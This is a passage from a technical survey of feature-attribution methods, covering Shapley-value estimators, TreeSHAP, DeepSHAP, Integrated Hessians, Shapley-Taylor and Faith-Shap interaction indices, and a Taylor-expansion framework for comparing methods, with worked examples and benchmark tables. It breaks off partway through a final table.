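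*PolySHAP* states that adding any number of interactions improves the estimates. In this benchmark, PolySHAP's error was about a thousand times smaller than LeverageSHAP's on one model of house prices but slightly larger on the other three models it could handle. Interactions helped OddSHAP more reliably. With 10,000 evaluations and about 1,000 terms, OddSHAP's squared error was 6 to 62 times smaller than LeverageSHAP's, but it began to overfit when it used too many terms.

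A fixed experimental design that assumes no interactions among five or more features had the lowest error on a tree model for cancer data. On the neural network for text, its error was 35 times OddSHAP's, so interactions among many features seem to matter more in neural networks than in tree models.

Even 100 evaluations per feature are too many when each one requires retraining a model. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses the coalitions one at a time. It fits a Gaussian process, which predicts the value of each untested coalition and the uncertainty of that prediction, and then evaluates the coalition expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Because Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, a formula gives this expected reduction directly. In tests with 8 to 101 players, the method was more accurate than the established estimators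 when evaluations were scarce.

### Shortcuts for trees and neural networks

TreeSHAP, in its interventional version, returns true Shapley values. It relies on the fact that exactly one leaf of a decision tree determines each output. Fix an input and a baseline, and consider the splits on the way to one leaf. Some features pass their splits only with the input's value, so they must be present for the model to reach the leaf. Others pass only with the baseline's value, so they must be absent. If there are p features of the first kind and n of the second, a leaf with output c adds

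c · (p − 1)! n!/(p + n)! to the score of each feature that must be present

and subtracts

c · p! (n − 1)!/(p + n)! from the score of each feature that must be absent.

Each fraction is the share of orderings in which adding that feature makes the leaf reachable or unreachable. If some feature fails a split with both values, no coalition reaches the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing.

The regression tree from Létoffé and colleagues has three leaves. At the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), they contribute as follows:

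| Leaf | Output | Adds to x₁ | Adds to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | | 0.5 | 1 |

The scores add up to 1.5, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. Computing them takes time proportional to the size of the tree and the number of baselines. If an ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, its scores are the sums of the trees' scores. This does not work for an ensemble that takes a majority vote.

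A second version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, is meant to estimate conditional values. When a split uses an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. This is fast and deterministic, but Chen notes that it only approximates the conditional average. Exact conditional values are hard to compute even for one tree, so some approximation of this kind is unavoidable.

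DeepSHAP also only approximates Shapley values, and it applies to neural networks. It extends DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation at the input with its activation at a baseline. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the derivative of each ReLU with the ratio of its change in output to its change in input. A chain rule combines these ratios into scores that satisfy completeness. DeepSHAP averages the scores over many baselines, and the computation required grows only with the size of the network and the number of baselines.

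The rule treats each neuron separately, so it can miss how features interact. Suppose a network computes min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The ReLU outputs 0 at both points, so its ratio is 0, and the rule gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Their Shapley values are both ½. Using more baselines would not remove this kind of error. Chen describes another method, DASP, as less biased, but it needs O(d²) evaluations and assumes that each neuron's inputs are independent.

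FastSHAP does most of the computation in advance by training a second network that takes an input and returns all the scores in one forward pass. The training objective is KernelSHAP's regression error, averaged over many inputs, so a perfectly trained network would output exact Shapley values. In practice, the scores are approximate and differ somewhat between training runs. The method saves computation overall when one needs explanations for very many inputs.

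### Long inputs to language models

A language model's input may have hundreds of words, and the output often depends on combinations of them. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are positive only in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) searches for such combinations directly. It replaces some of the words with a mask symbol, runs the model, and records one number, such as the logit for a positive review. For generated text, the number measures how likely the model's original answer is given the masked input.

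SPEX assumes that only a few Fourier terms are large. Testing every possible group of words is infeasible, so it uses masks that sort the terms into 256 bins, each holding the sum of its terms. If a bin contains one large term, shifting the masks flips that term's sign in a pattern that identifies its words. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can identify the words even when small terms in the same bin add noise. It then subtracts the terms it has found and searches again.

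In one test, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a question about a trolley that was rolling away from the people on the track, so nobody needed to pull the lever. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of the word "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among these two words plus "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model had matched the question to the familiar version of the puzzle.

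For 100 words and interactions of up to five, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model, according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*. They reduced this about tenfold by exploiting another regularity. When a group of words has a large Fourier term, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, over 80% of the groups with one member removed were also among the largest terms. Boosted trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX works in four steps:

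1. Mask random subsets of the input.
2. Query the language model with each masked version.
3. Fit boosted trees that predict the model's output from the mask.
4. Extract the Fourier terms from the trees and keep the largest, about 200 in their tests.

An optional regression then refines the coefficients. The procedure was about three times as fast as SPEX for a small text model and five times as fast for a larger image-and-text model. OddSHAP's formula converts the extracted terms into Shapley values. However, these are the Shapley values of the fitted trees rather than of the original model, and the results for uncorrected trees in the benchmark above show how much less accurate this can make them.

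Both studies measure faithfulness by using the extracted terms to predict the model's output for new random masks. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average output. ProxySPEX improved on a sparse linear regression by roughly 15 to 25%. SHAP estimates did far worse than that regression, and Butler and colleagues report an R² below zero for them, which is worse than guessing the average.

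This is a reason not to add up Shapley values to predict the output when half of a text is missing, but it does not show that the estimates were wrong. Suppose an output is 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word's exact Shapley value is ⅓, so adding the values predicts ⅔ when any two of the words are present, but the true output is 0. Over all eight masks, these predictions have an R² of −0.9. Random masks mostly produce medium-sized coalitions, while KernelSHAP's regression gives most weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full.

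Explaining a simpler model in place of the language model can also give exact scores. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores the tokens of a source text by their contribution to one token of the answer. It stores each source token with a numerical summary of the text before it, and the entries most similar to the answer so far vote on the next token. Computing Shapley values for this nearest-neighbour vote takes time proportional to the square of the number of tokens. On two benchmarks, the method identified supporting tokens 11 to 23% more accurately than earlier methods. However, its scores are exact only for the vote and may differ from the language model's Shapley values.

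## Second-order and higher-order terms

With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley value and integrated gradients both give each feature of x₁x₂ a score of ½ at (1, 1). They give the same scores for ½x₁ + ½x₂, where each feature adds ½ on its own. In x₁x₂, neither feature adds anything without the other, so the effect belongs to the pair, but one score per feature cannot show this difference.

An interaction can also hide a feature's effect completely. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) uses the example of an exclusive-or network, whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero when both are off and when both are on. When both are on, the scores are zero because the negative interaction between the features cancels their positive individual effects.

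### The Hessian and its cost

In the second-order Taylor term, the two equal summands for features i and j add up to

Hᵢⱼ(a)·(xᵢ − aᵢ)(xⱼ − aⱼ).

For x₁x₂ expanded around (0, 0), this gives the pair the whole output at (1, 1) and the single features nothing.

The Hessian has d² entries, but software can compute a column at a time. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector u gives the rate at which the gradient changes in direction u. Software can compute this product by differentiating the number ∇f(x)·u, which takes a small multiple of the computation for one gradient. If u is 1 for feature j and 0 elsewhere, the product is column j, which holds all the interactions of feature j. Computing the full Hessian takes d such products, and storing it for an image of 50,176 pixels takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

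For a ReLU network, the second-order and higher-order Taylor terms are zero inside each linear region, because the gradient is constant there. Any interaction between features comes entirely from the kinks between regions. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 if we set either feature to 0, just as x₁x₂ does.

Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network, without retraining, with the smooth function

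softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)).

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, so its second derivative is a bump around z = 0 with height β/4. A larger β brings the function closer to ReLU but makes the bump narrower. With β = 10, the second derivative is 2.5 at z = 0 but only about 0.0005 at the input (1, 1), where z = 1, so the Hessian there would still show almost no interaction. As in other cases of saturation, averaging along a path helps.

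### Integrated Hessians

The integrated gradients score φᵢ(x) is itself a function of the input. Integrated Hessians, the method of Janizek and colleagues, applies integrated gradients to that function, which measures how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i. For two different features, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt,

where s and t are the fractions of the path travelled in the two integrations. When i = j, the derivative also acts on the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in φᵢ, which adds a first-order term:

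(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt.

The pairwise scores also satisfy completeness. Because φᵢ is zero at the baseline, the scores Γᵢⱼ for a fixed i add up to φᵢ, and all d² scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). For the exclusive-or function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂ are ½ each, and Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are −½ each, which shows the terms that cancel to make φ₁ and φ₂ zero.

The sizes are harder to interpret, since each feature alone would raise the output by 1, not ½. Janizek and colleagues describe Γᵢᵢ as the main effect of feature i, but it also includes part of the interaction. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), all four scores are ¼, so the single features get half of the effect even though neither has any effect alone. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), smoothed with a very large β, the pair gets only about 35% of the effect.

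Janizek and colleagues needed fewer than 300 sample points, and often about 50, for the scores to add up approximately. Each point requires a full Hessian, so 50 points with 500 features take 25,000 Hessian-vector products. For a single softplus unit, they prove that the number of points needed grows at most in proportion to dβ². A smaller β saves computation, but the scores then describe a smoother model than the original.

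A transformer rated the film-review example "this movie was not bad" positive with 98.2% confidence, while a simpler convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. Integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in the transformer. In the convolutional network, it found mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

### Repeating the step

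Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) extend this idea to any order in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*. They treat the step from f to φᵢ as an operator Aᵢ that turns one function into another. Applying two operators gives Integrated Hessians, and applying three gives a score for each triple of features. At each order, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), and summing them over one index gives the scores of the order below.

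They tested the theory on a Gaussian process fitted to 500 noisy samples from 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈. The second- and third-order scores recovered the interactions in the formula. A second example used the predicted prices of three houses in Taipei, for which distance to the metro, latitude and the number of nearby shops appeared to act jointly. There is no correct answer to check those explanations against, so the houses only illustrate the method.

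The share of an interaction that leaks into scores for fewer features grows with the order. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), each of the 27 third-order scores is 1/27, and only six of them involve all three features. Only about 22% of this pure three-way interaction is therefore assigned to all three features together.

### Similarity between two inputs

Image search and similar systems compare two inputs, x and u, by computing a list of numbers h₁, …, hₖ for each and taking the dot product of the two lists, Σₘ hₘ(x)hₘ(u). Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, divide this similarity among pairs of features, one from x and one from u.

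Here ReLU causes no difficulty, because the second derivative with respect to xᵢ and uⱼ is a sum of products of ordinary gradients. For networks without biases, an expansion around a point close to zero leaves only the pair terms:

Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ [xᵢ · ∂hₘ/∂xᵢ(x)] · [uⱼ · ∂hₘ/∂uⱼ(u)].

Both brackets are gradient times input, so the scores are noisy in deep networks, as gradient times input is. Eberle and colleagues' BiLRP puts LRP scores in the brackets instead. They derive it as a second-order deep Taylor decomposition, which expands the relevance of a pair of neurons around a root found by lowering the activations for both inputs. A direct implementation would store a relevance for every pair of neurons. But the relevances factor, so BiLRP needs only 2k ordinary LRP passes, k for each input, and multiplies the results at the end.

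Take h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the two neurons from the LRP example, and compare x = (3, 1) with u = (1, 1). The neurons output (5, 4) and (1, 2), so the similarity is 5 + 8 = 13. The gamma rule divides it as follows:

| Pair | γ = 0 | Very large γ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and u₁ | 15 | 8 |
| x₁ and u₂ | −3 | 3 |
| x₂ and u₁ | −1 | 1 |
| x₂ and u₂ | 2 | 1 |

The first column equals the Hessian formula above. Eberle and colleagues report that non-zero γ gave better explanations in tests on a network trained to copy a hand-written similarity function with known explanations. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) applies BiLRP to learned image representations and draws the scores as lines between two pictures. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), researchers have also used BiLRP on text encoders, and the main related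 method there is integrated Jacobians, which multiplies path-averaged gradients instead of LRP scores.

### Walks through a graph

A graph neural network takes a graph, such as a molecule, and in each layer every node combines its own values with those of its neighbours, so the output can depend on many edges jointly. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) begins with a higher-order Taylor expansion in the edges, but the expansion's higher-order derivatives are hard to extract from a large model. The paper's practical method, GNN-LRP, scores walks, which are sequences with one node per layer. The backward pass for a walk keeps only the relevance that flows through the walk's node in each layer. The scores of all walks add up to the output if the LRP rule conserves relevance. Because a walk lists its nodes in layer order, it also shows in which layer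 the network used each edge.

The number of walks grows exponentially with depth. If each of 100 nodes receives messages from four nodes, including itself, there are 6,400 walks through three layers and 409,600 through six. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds the most relevant walks without listing them all. The relevance of a walk between single neurons is a product of the shares passed on at each step, so the search can find the exact top walks in polynomial time by extending the best partial walks layer by layer. Walks between nodes first require a sum over the neurons inside each node, and the fast search is only approximate.

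### Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

Coalition methods replace the second derivative with a difference of four outputs:

Δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The second-order difference for features i and j is positive if i adds more to coalition T when j is also present. Computing it requires no derivatives, so ReLU networks don't need smoothing. The older Shapley interaction index averages these differences but leaves the single-feature scores at their Shapley values. Those values already account for the whole output, so adding the pair scores breaks completeness.

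*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restores efficiency, the property that all the scores sum to the difference between v for the full feature set and v(∅). When only single features and pairs are scored, feature i gets v({i}) − v(∅), its effect when added alone. The pair {i, j} gets the average of Δᵢⱼv(T) over all orderings of the features, where T is the set of features that precede both i and j.

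The name comes from an exact parallel. Let g(t) be the expected value of a coalition that includes each feature independently with probability t. Then g(0) is the value of the empty coalition, g(1) is the value of the full one, and Taylor's theorem gives

g(1) = g(0) + g′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · g″(t) dt.

The single scores add up to g′(0). The pair scores add up to the integral, which is the remainder of the first-order expansion. If the largest groups have k members, the scores of smaller groups are the ordinary Taylor terms at the empty coalition, and the scores of the groups of size k add up to the whole remainder. When k = 1, the remainder is everything except g(0), and the scores are the ordinary Shapley values.

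In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) start from KernelSHAP's regression instead. They keep its weights but add a term for every group of features up to the chosen size. They report the group terms as separate scores, which PolySHAP does not. They prove that among all indices from such regressions, only the one with these weights satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity.

The two indices divide a three-way interaction differently. If its dividend is c, Shapley-Taylor gives c/3 to each of the three pairs. Faith-Shap gives c/2 to each pair and −c/6 to each single feature. For the study-room model, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, this means:

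| | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the book | 3 | 2.67 |
| Score of the desk, and of the lamp | 0 | −0.33 |
| Score of each pair | 0.67 | 1 |
| Prediction for the desk alone (true value 0) | 0 | −0.33 |
| Prediction for book and desk (true value 3) | 3.67 | 3.33 |

Faith-Shap's squared errors over all eight coalitions add up to half those of Shapley-Taylor. The tradeoff is that Faith-Shap gives the desk a negative score, even though adding the desk never lowers the output.

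Tsai and colleagues give an example that favours their index, Faith-Shap, more clearly. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 through poor cooperation. Shapley-Taylor gives every person 0 and every pair +0.1, because it scores individuals only by what they achieve alone. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the example. I expect Shapley-Taylor to be most useful when a feature's effect on its own is meaningful, which it isn't here.

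Tsai and colleagues also counted how many model evaluations each method needed to reach a set accuracy. On film reviews cut to about 15 words, Faith-Shap needed 887 and Shapley-Taylor needed 2,781. On bank data with 17 features, the counts were 894 and 7,368. The researchers estimated Faith-Shap by regression and Shapley-Taylor by sampling orderings, so the difference may come partly from the estimators. For longer texts, SPEX and ProxySPEX search for the large interactions directly.

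### Sets of pixels

Images have too many pairs of pixels to score them all. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use the Hessian only to find groups of pixels and score the groups by other means:

1. Divide the image into regions with a segmentation model, and start from the pixel in a region with the highest integrated gradients score.
2. Compute the second derivatives between that pixel and all others, and add those above a threshold to the set.
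3. Repeat from the most strongly interacting pixel until the set has 2,000 features, or 3,000 for bird photographs.
4. Score the set by the slope of the output in the direction of its pixels, averaged along a path from the baseline and over random subsets.

They build five sets per image. Like Janizek and colleagues, they smooth the ReLUs first, but they chose another function because they found softplus too noisy.

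To test faithfulness, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels and measured how far accuracy fell. The table shows the results for ImageNet and for CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and higher values are better. MoXI scores image patches with a variant of Shapley interactions.

| Images and classifier | Integrated gradients | MoXI | H-Sets | H-Sets, random starting pixel |
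|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

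H-Sets came first in every row, but its lead over integrated gradients was small on the bird photographs. When it started from random pixels, it fell behind integrated gradients on three of the four bird classifiers. Much of its success on the bird photographs therefore seems to come from the first-order scores that choose the starting pixels, not from the Hessian.

The maps are also much sparser than those of integrated gradients, partly because the method caps the size of the sets. The set scores use absolute slopes, so they cannot show evidence against a class. The absolute values also break linearity, which Mehrotra and colleagues list among the method's properties, because f and −f get the same scores instead of opposite ones. The method took 25 seconds on average on VGG16 with bird photographs.

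### Explaining one score with another

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) addresses the leak in Integrated Hessians. Like Integrated Hessians, it explains the score of feature i, but it keeps i present throughout. The players in its game are the other features, and the value of a coalition is the score of i when only i and the coalition are present. The score of i with no other feature present is its individual effect, and the Shapley value of feature j in this game is j's influence on i. By efficiency, the individual effect and the influences of all the other features add up to the original score of i.

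For x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, the output is 10, of which 9 comes from the interaction:

| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Influence of x₂ on x₁ | Influence of x₁ on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Metagame with integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Metagame with Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The metagame correctly assigns x₂ zero effect on its own. With Shapley values, the two influences always add up to the pair's Shapley-Taylor score, which is 9 here. The influences can differ depending on direction, but the second and third rows explain the same model, so the asymmetry depends as much on the first-order method as on the model.

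The framework accepts any attribution method that can run on masked inputs, including AttnLRP. Baniecki and colleagues tested it on CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They combined four pictures into a grid, wrote a text naming one to four of the pictured objects, and measured how much of the interaction fell between each word and the right picture. With four objects, attention maps scored 0.25, the same as chance, and their metagame version scored 0.90. This comparison favored the metagame, because a single map for the whole text cannot link words to pictures. Two existing second-order methods scored 0.79 and 0.86. On the larger MetaCLIP-2, the better of these two tied with the metagame at 0.86 but took much longer to compute.

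Computing the metagame exactly requires first-order scores for every coalition, which means 1,024 attributions for a ten-word text. Baniecki and colleagues recommend sampling when there are about 20 or more players. For language models, they examined only a few prompts and did not measure faithfulness.

### More numbers to read

A sentence of 20 words has 20 single scores, 190 pair scores and 1,140 triple scores. An image of 50,176 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, so nobody could read all the scores even if they could be computed instantly. Showing only the largest interactions shortens the list, but the omitted ones may add up to a large total. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge the burden on the user and suggest starting from the first-order scores and expanding one feature at a time, which adds only d numbers per step.

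Single-feature scores also change meaning once pairs are scored separately. In the study-room model, the book's score is 3.67 as a Shapley value, 3 under Shapley-Taylor and 2.67 under Faith-Shap, so a reader has to know the index and its order before comparing two explanations.

The sign of an interaction also needs careful interpretation. In one film review, Janizek and colleagues found positive interactions between several negative adjectives describing the same film, because each additional adjective still lowered the predicted rating, but by less when the rating was already low.

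## How each method divides the same Taylor terms

In the study-room model, the Shapley value divided each interaction equally among its members. To see how other attribution methods divide the same interactions, Deng and colleagues expand the model in a Taylor series around the baseline and rewrite fourteen methods as rules for dividing the terms.

### Sorting the terms by feature

With baseline b, a typical term of the series is

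c · (x₁ − b₁)^k₁ · … · (x_d − b_d)^k_d,

where the exponents k are whole numbers and c is the matching derivative of f at b, divided by k₁! · … · k_d!. A feature takes part in the term if its exponent is above zero. A term such as (x₁ − b₁)² involves x₁ alone, and Deng and colleagues call the sum of all such terms the independent effect of x₁. A term such as (x₁ − b₁)²(x₂ − b₂) belongs to the interaction of x₁ and x₂.

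All the terms over one set of features S add up to its Harsanyi dividend a(S). To see why, take a coalition T and set the absent features to their baseline values. Any term that involves an absent feature now contains the factor bⱼ − bⱼ = 0 and vanishes, while the terms that involve only features in T keep their values. If J(S) is the sum of the terms whose features are exactly those in S, then

v(T) = f(b) + Σ J(S), summed over all nonempty S inside T.

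The dividends satisfy the same equations by definition, and the equations have only one solution. The equations for single-feature coalitions determine J for single features, those for pairs then determine J for pairs, and so on. So J(S) = a(S).

A few model outputs can replace infinitely many derivatives. For two features, the joint terms sum to f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, x₂) + f(b₁, b₂).

### Five ways to divide one output

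Let f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₁²x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output is 5. A polynomial is its own Taylor series, so x₁ has an independent effect of 3 and the two features have an interaction of 2. All five methods below give the 3 to x₁, but they treat the interaction differently:

| Method | Share of the interaction for x₁ | Share for x₂ | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 times the term | 1 times the term | 7 and 2 | 9 |
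| First-order Taylor at the baseline | None | None | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| Removing one feature at a time | All | All | 5 and 2 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4.33 and 0.67 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 and 1 | 5 |

Gradient times input counts each term as many times as its degree. For example, the derivative of x₁² is 2x₁, and multiplying by x₁ gives 2x₁², twice the original term. Gradient times input therefore counts the interaction three times, for a total of 3 + 6 = 9. The first-order expansion makes the opposite error and omits the interaction.

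Setting either feature to 0 removes the whole interaction. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, therefore credits each feature with all of it, so the attributions add up to 2 more than they should.

Integrated gradients follows the rule for monomials, which divides a term in proportion to its exponents. At a fraction α of the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slopes of 2x₁²x₂ are 4α² for x₁ and 2α² for x₂. The average of α² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the features get 4/3 and 2/3. In general, if a term's exponents add up to K and feature i has exponent kᵢ, the feature's slope multiplied by its input value is kᵢ · α^(K−1) times the term's value at the input. The average of α^(K−1) is 1/K, so the feature's share is kᵢ/K.

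The Shapley value ignores the exponents. It compares only present with absent, and the interaction disappears as soon as either feature is absent.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses a more extreme case, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. At (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 100/101 and x₂ 1/101, while the Shapley value gives each ½. Both answers are defensible. Lowering x₁ by 1% cuts the output by 63%, while lowering x₂ by 1% cuts it by only 1%, but setting either feature to zero removes the entire output. The choice depends on whether partial changes in a feature are meaningful, as they are for a dose of medicine but not for a yes-or-no answer coded as 1 or 0.

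The sharing rules also explain the earlier example (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), where integrated gradients gave 180 and 36 and the Shapley value gave 170 and 46. The independent effects are 125 and 1, which leaves an interaction of 90, made up of 3x₁²x₂ = 75 and 3x₁x₂² = 15. Integrated gradients gives x₁ two thirds of the 75 and one third of the 15, or 55, while the Shapley value gives it half of the 90, or 45.

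Because x₁ is large here, the term where it has the higher exponent is also the larger one. Deng and colleagues suspect that integrated gradients favours bright pixels in this way, and suggest that the Shapley value may suit image classification better. But the exponents do not depend on brightness, so the strength of this effect must depend on the model.

### Turning integrated gradients into the Shapley value

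The game theorist Guillermo Owen found an exact link between the two methods, which the survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) dates to 1972. Suppose each feature i is present with probability tᵢ, independently of the others. The expected value of the resulting coalition is

F(t₁, …, t_d) = Σ_S v(S) · Π_{i in S} tᵢ · Π_{i not in S} (1 − tᵢ).

This function is the multilinear extension of the game, where "multilinear" means that no variable has an exponent above 1. It equals the value of one coalition when every tᵢ is 0 or 1, and it interpolates in between. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) proves that it is the only multilinear polynomial that agrees with the game on all coalitions.

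For 3x₁ + 2x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the empty coalition is worth 0, x₁ alone 3, x₂ alone 0 and both together 5. So

F = 3t₁(1 − t₂) + 5t₁t₂ = 3t₁ + 2t₁t₂.

F no longer contains the squared term. Integrated gradients, applied to F from (0, 0) to (1, 1), averages the slopes 3 + 2t₂ and 2t₁ along the diagonal. The averages are 4 and 1, which are the Shapley values of the original model.

The same happens in every game. All members of S are present with a probability equal to the product of their tᵢ, so F is the sum of the dividends a(S), each multiplied by that product. Every exponent is 1, which makes sharing by exponent the same as sharing equally. As a formula,

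φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂tᵢ(t, …, t) dt.

*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes out the derivative on the diagonal, which is the average effect of adding feature i when each other feature is present with probability t. One of the samplers described earlier estimates this average at random values of t. According to *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, one can also use evenly spaced values of t and apply the trapezoid rule.

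The link does not make Shapley values easy to compute, because F is a sum over all 2ᵈ coalitions. It does show that, halfway along the path from a black baseline, integrated gradients evaluates the model on the photograph with every pixel at half brightness, while the Shapley value averages over photographs in which each pixel is equally likely to be unchanged or black.

### When the two methods agree

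The two methods agree if the model is already multilinear, since f and F are then the same function. They also agree on a sum of smooth one-feature functions, which has no interactions to share. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, also find agreement on products of the form h(z₁)h(z₂)…h(z_k) and on sums of such products. Here h is any differentiable function, the same for every feature in a product, and zᵢ is the fraction of the way that feature i has moved from its baseline to its actual value.

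The k features are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each has a Shapley value of (h(1)ᵏ − h(0)ᵏ)/k. Integrated gradients gives each feature the integral of h′(α)h(α)ᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which equals the same value.

For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature a score of 3.19 for exp(x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The function's Taylor series contains terms with unequal exponents, such as ½x₁²x₂, but each has a mirror image, here ½x₁x₂², so the unequal shares cancel. At (2, 1) they no longer cancel, because x₁ is twice as far from its baseline as x₂. Integrated gradients gives 12.72 and 6.36, and the Shapley values are 11.88 and 7.21. Hama and colleagues call the interactions they cover "quite special", since swapping the features must leave them unchanged.

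Hama and colleagues also use the link to avoid evaluating every coalition in Cohort Shapley, an existing method that defines a coalition's value as the average prediction over the examples in a dataset that resemble the input on the coalition's features. They weight each example by the product of 1 − zⱼ over all features j on which it differs from the input. As every zⱼ rises from 0 to 1, the weights of dissimilar examples gradually fall to 0, and integrated gradients divides the resulting change in the weighted average among the features. The computation per step grows only with the number of examples times the number of features.

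The match with cohort Shapley is not exact, because the weighted average is a ratio of two multilinear functions. Hama and colleagues prove that with many features, this ratio is nearly multilinear over almost all combinations of z. The theorem gives less support than it seems to, because over most of that range the dissimilar examples have almost no weight and the average is already close to the prediction being explained. Most of the change that the scores divide up happens in the small remaining part. The experiment is more convincing, since the approximation ranked features nearly as well as exact cohort Shapley on particle-collision data with 16 features.

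### Three principles and a test of the formulas

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful division of the terms:

| Principle | Requirement | Methods that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Low approximation error | The scores cover almost all of the series | Gradient times input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM |
| No unrelated allocation | A term goes only to features that take part in it | Deep Taylor, the αβ-rule, removing patches of pixels |
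| Complete allocation | The shares of each term add up to the term | Removing single features or patches, Prediction Difference |

Prediction Difference removes single features but averages over several replacement values. When a method removes a patch of pixels, it assigns the effect of the whole patch to every pixel in it, including effects that don't involve that pixel. The αβ-rule and deep Taylor fail for a related reason: they divide a neuron's output among the inputs with positive contributions, even though that output includes interactions among inputs with negative contributions.

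Integrated gradients, expected gradients, the Shapley value, DeepSHAP and two versions of DeepLIFT satisfy all three principles. The principles do not require equal shares, so they would also allow 5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which gives the whole interaction to x₁.

The list has also changed. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), the third principle was an unbiased choice of baseline. Both versions report that methods meeting more principles tend to do better in tests. In the later version, methods that meet all three usually predicted output changes more accurately on small digit classifiers and were slightly better on average at locating objects in photographs. This is only weak evidence for any one principle, because a similar pattern appeared with two different lists. Deng and colleagues also say that meeting the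 principles does not make a method ideal.

To check their formulas, they compared the scores from the Taylor terms with the scores from running each method. They used two models of handwritten digits, a quadratic polynomial and a three-layer network with sigmoid units. The average differences, relative to the size of the true scores, were:

| Method | Quadratic polynomial | Sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|
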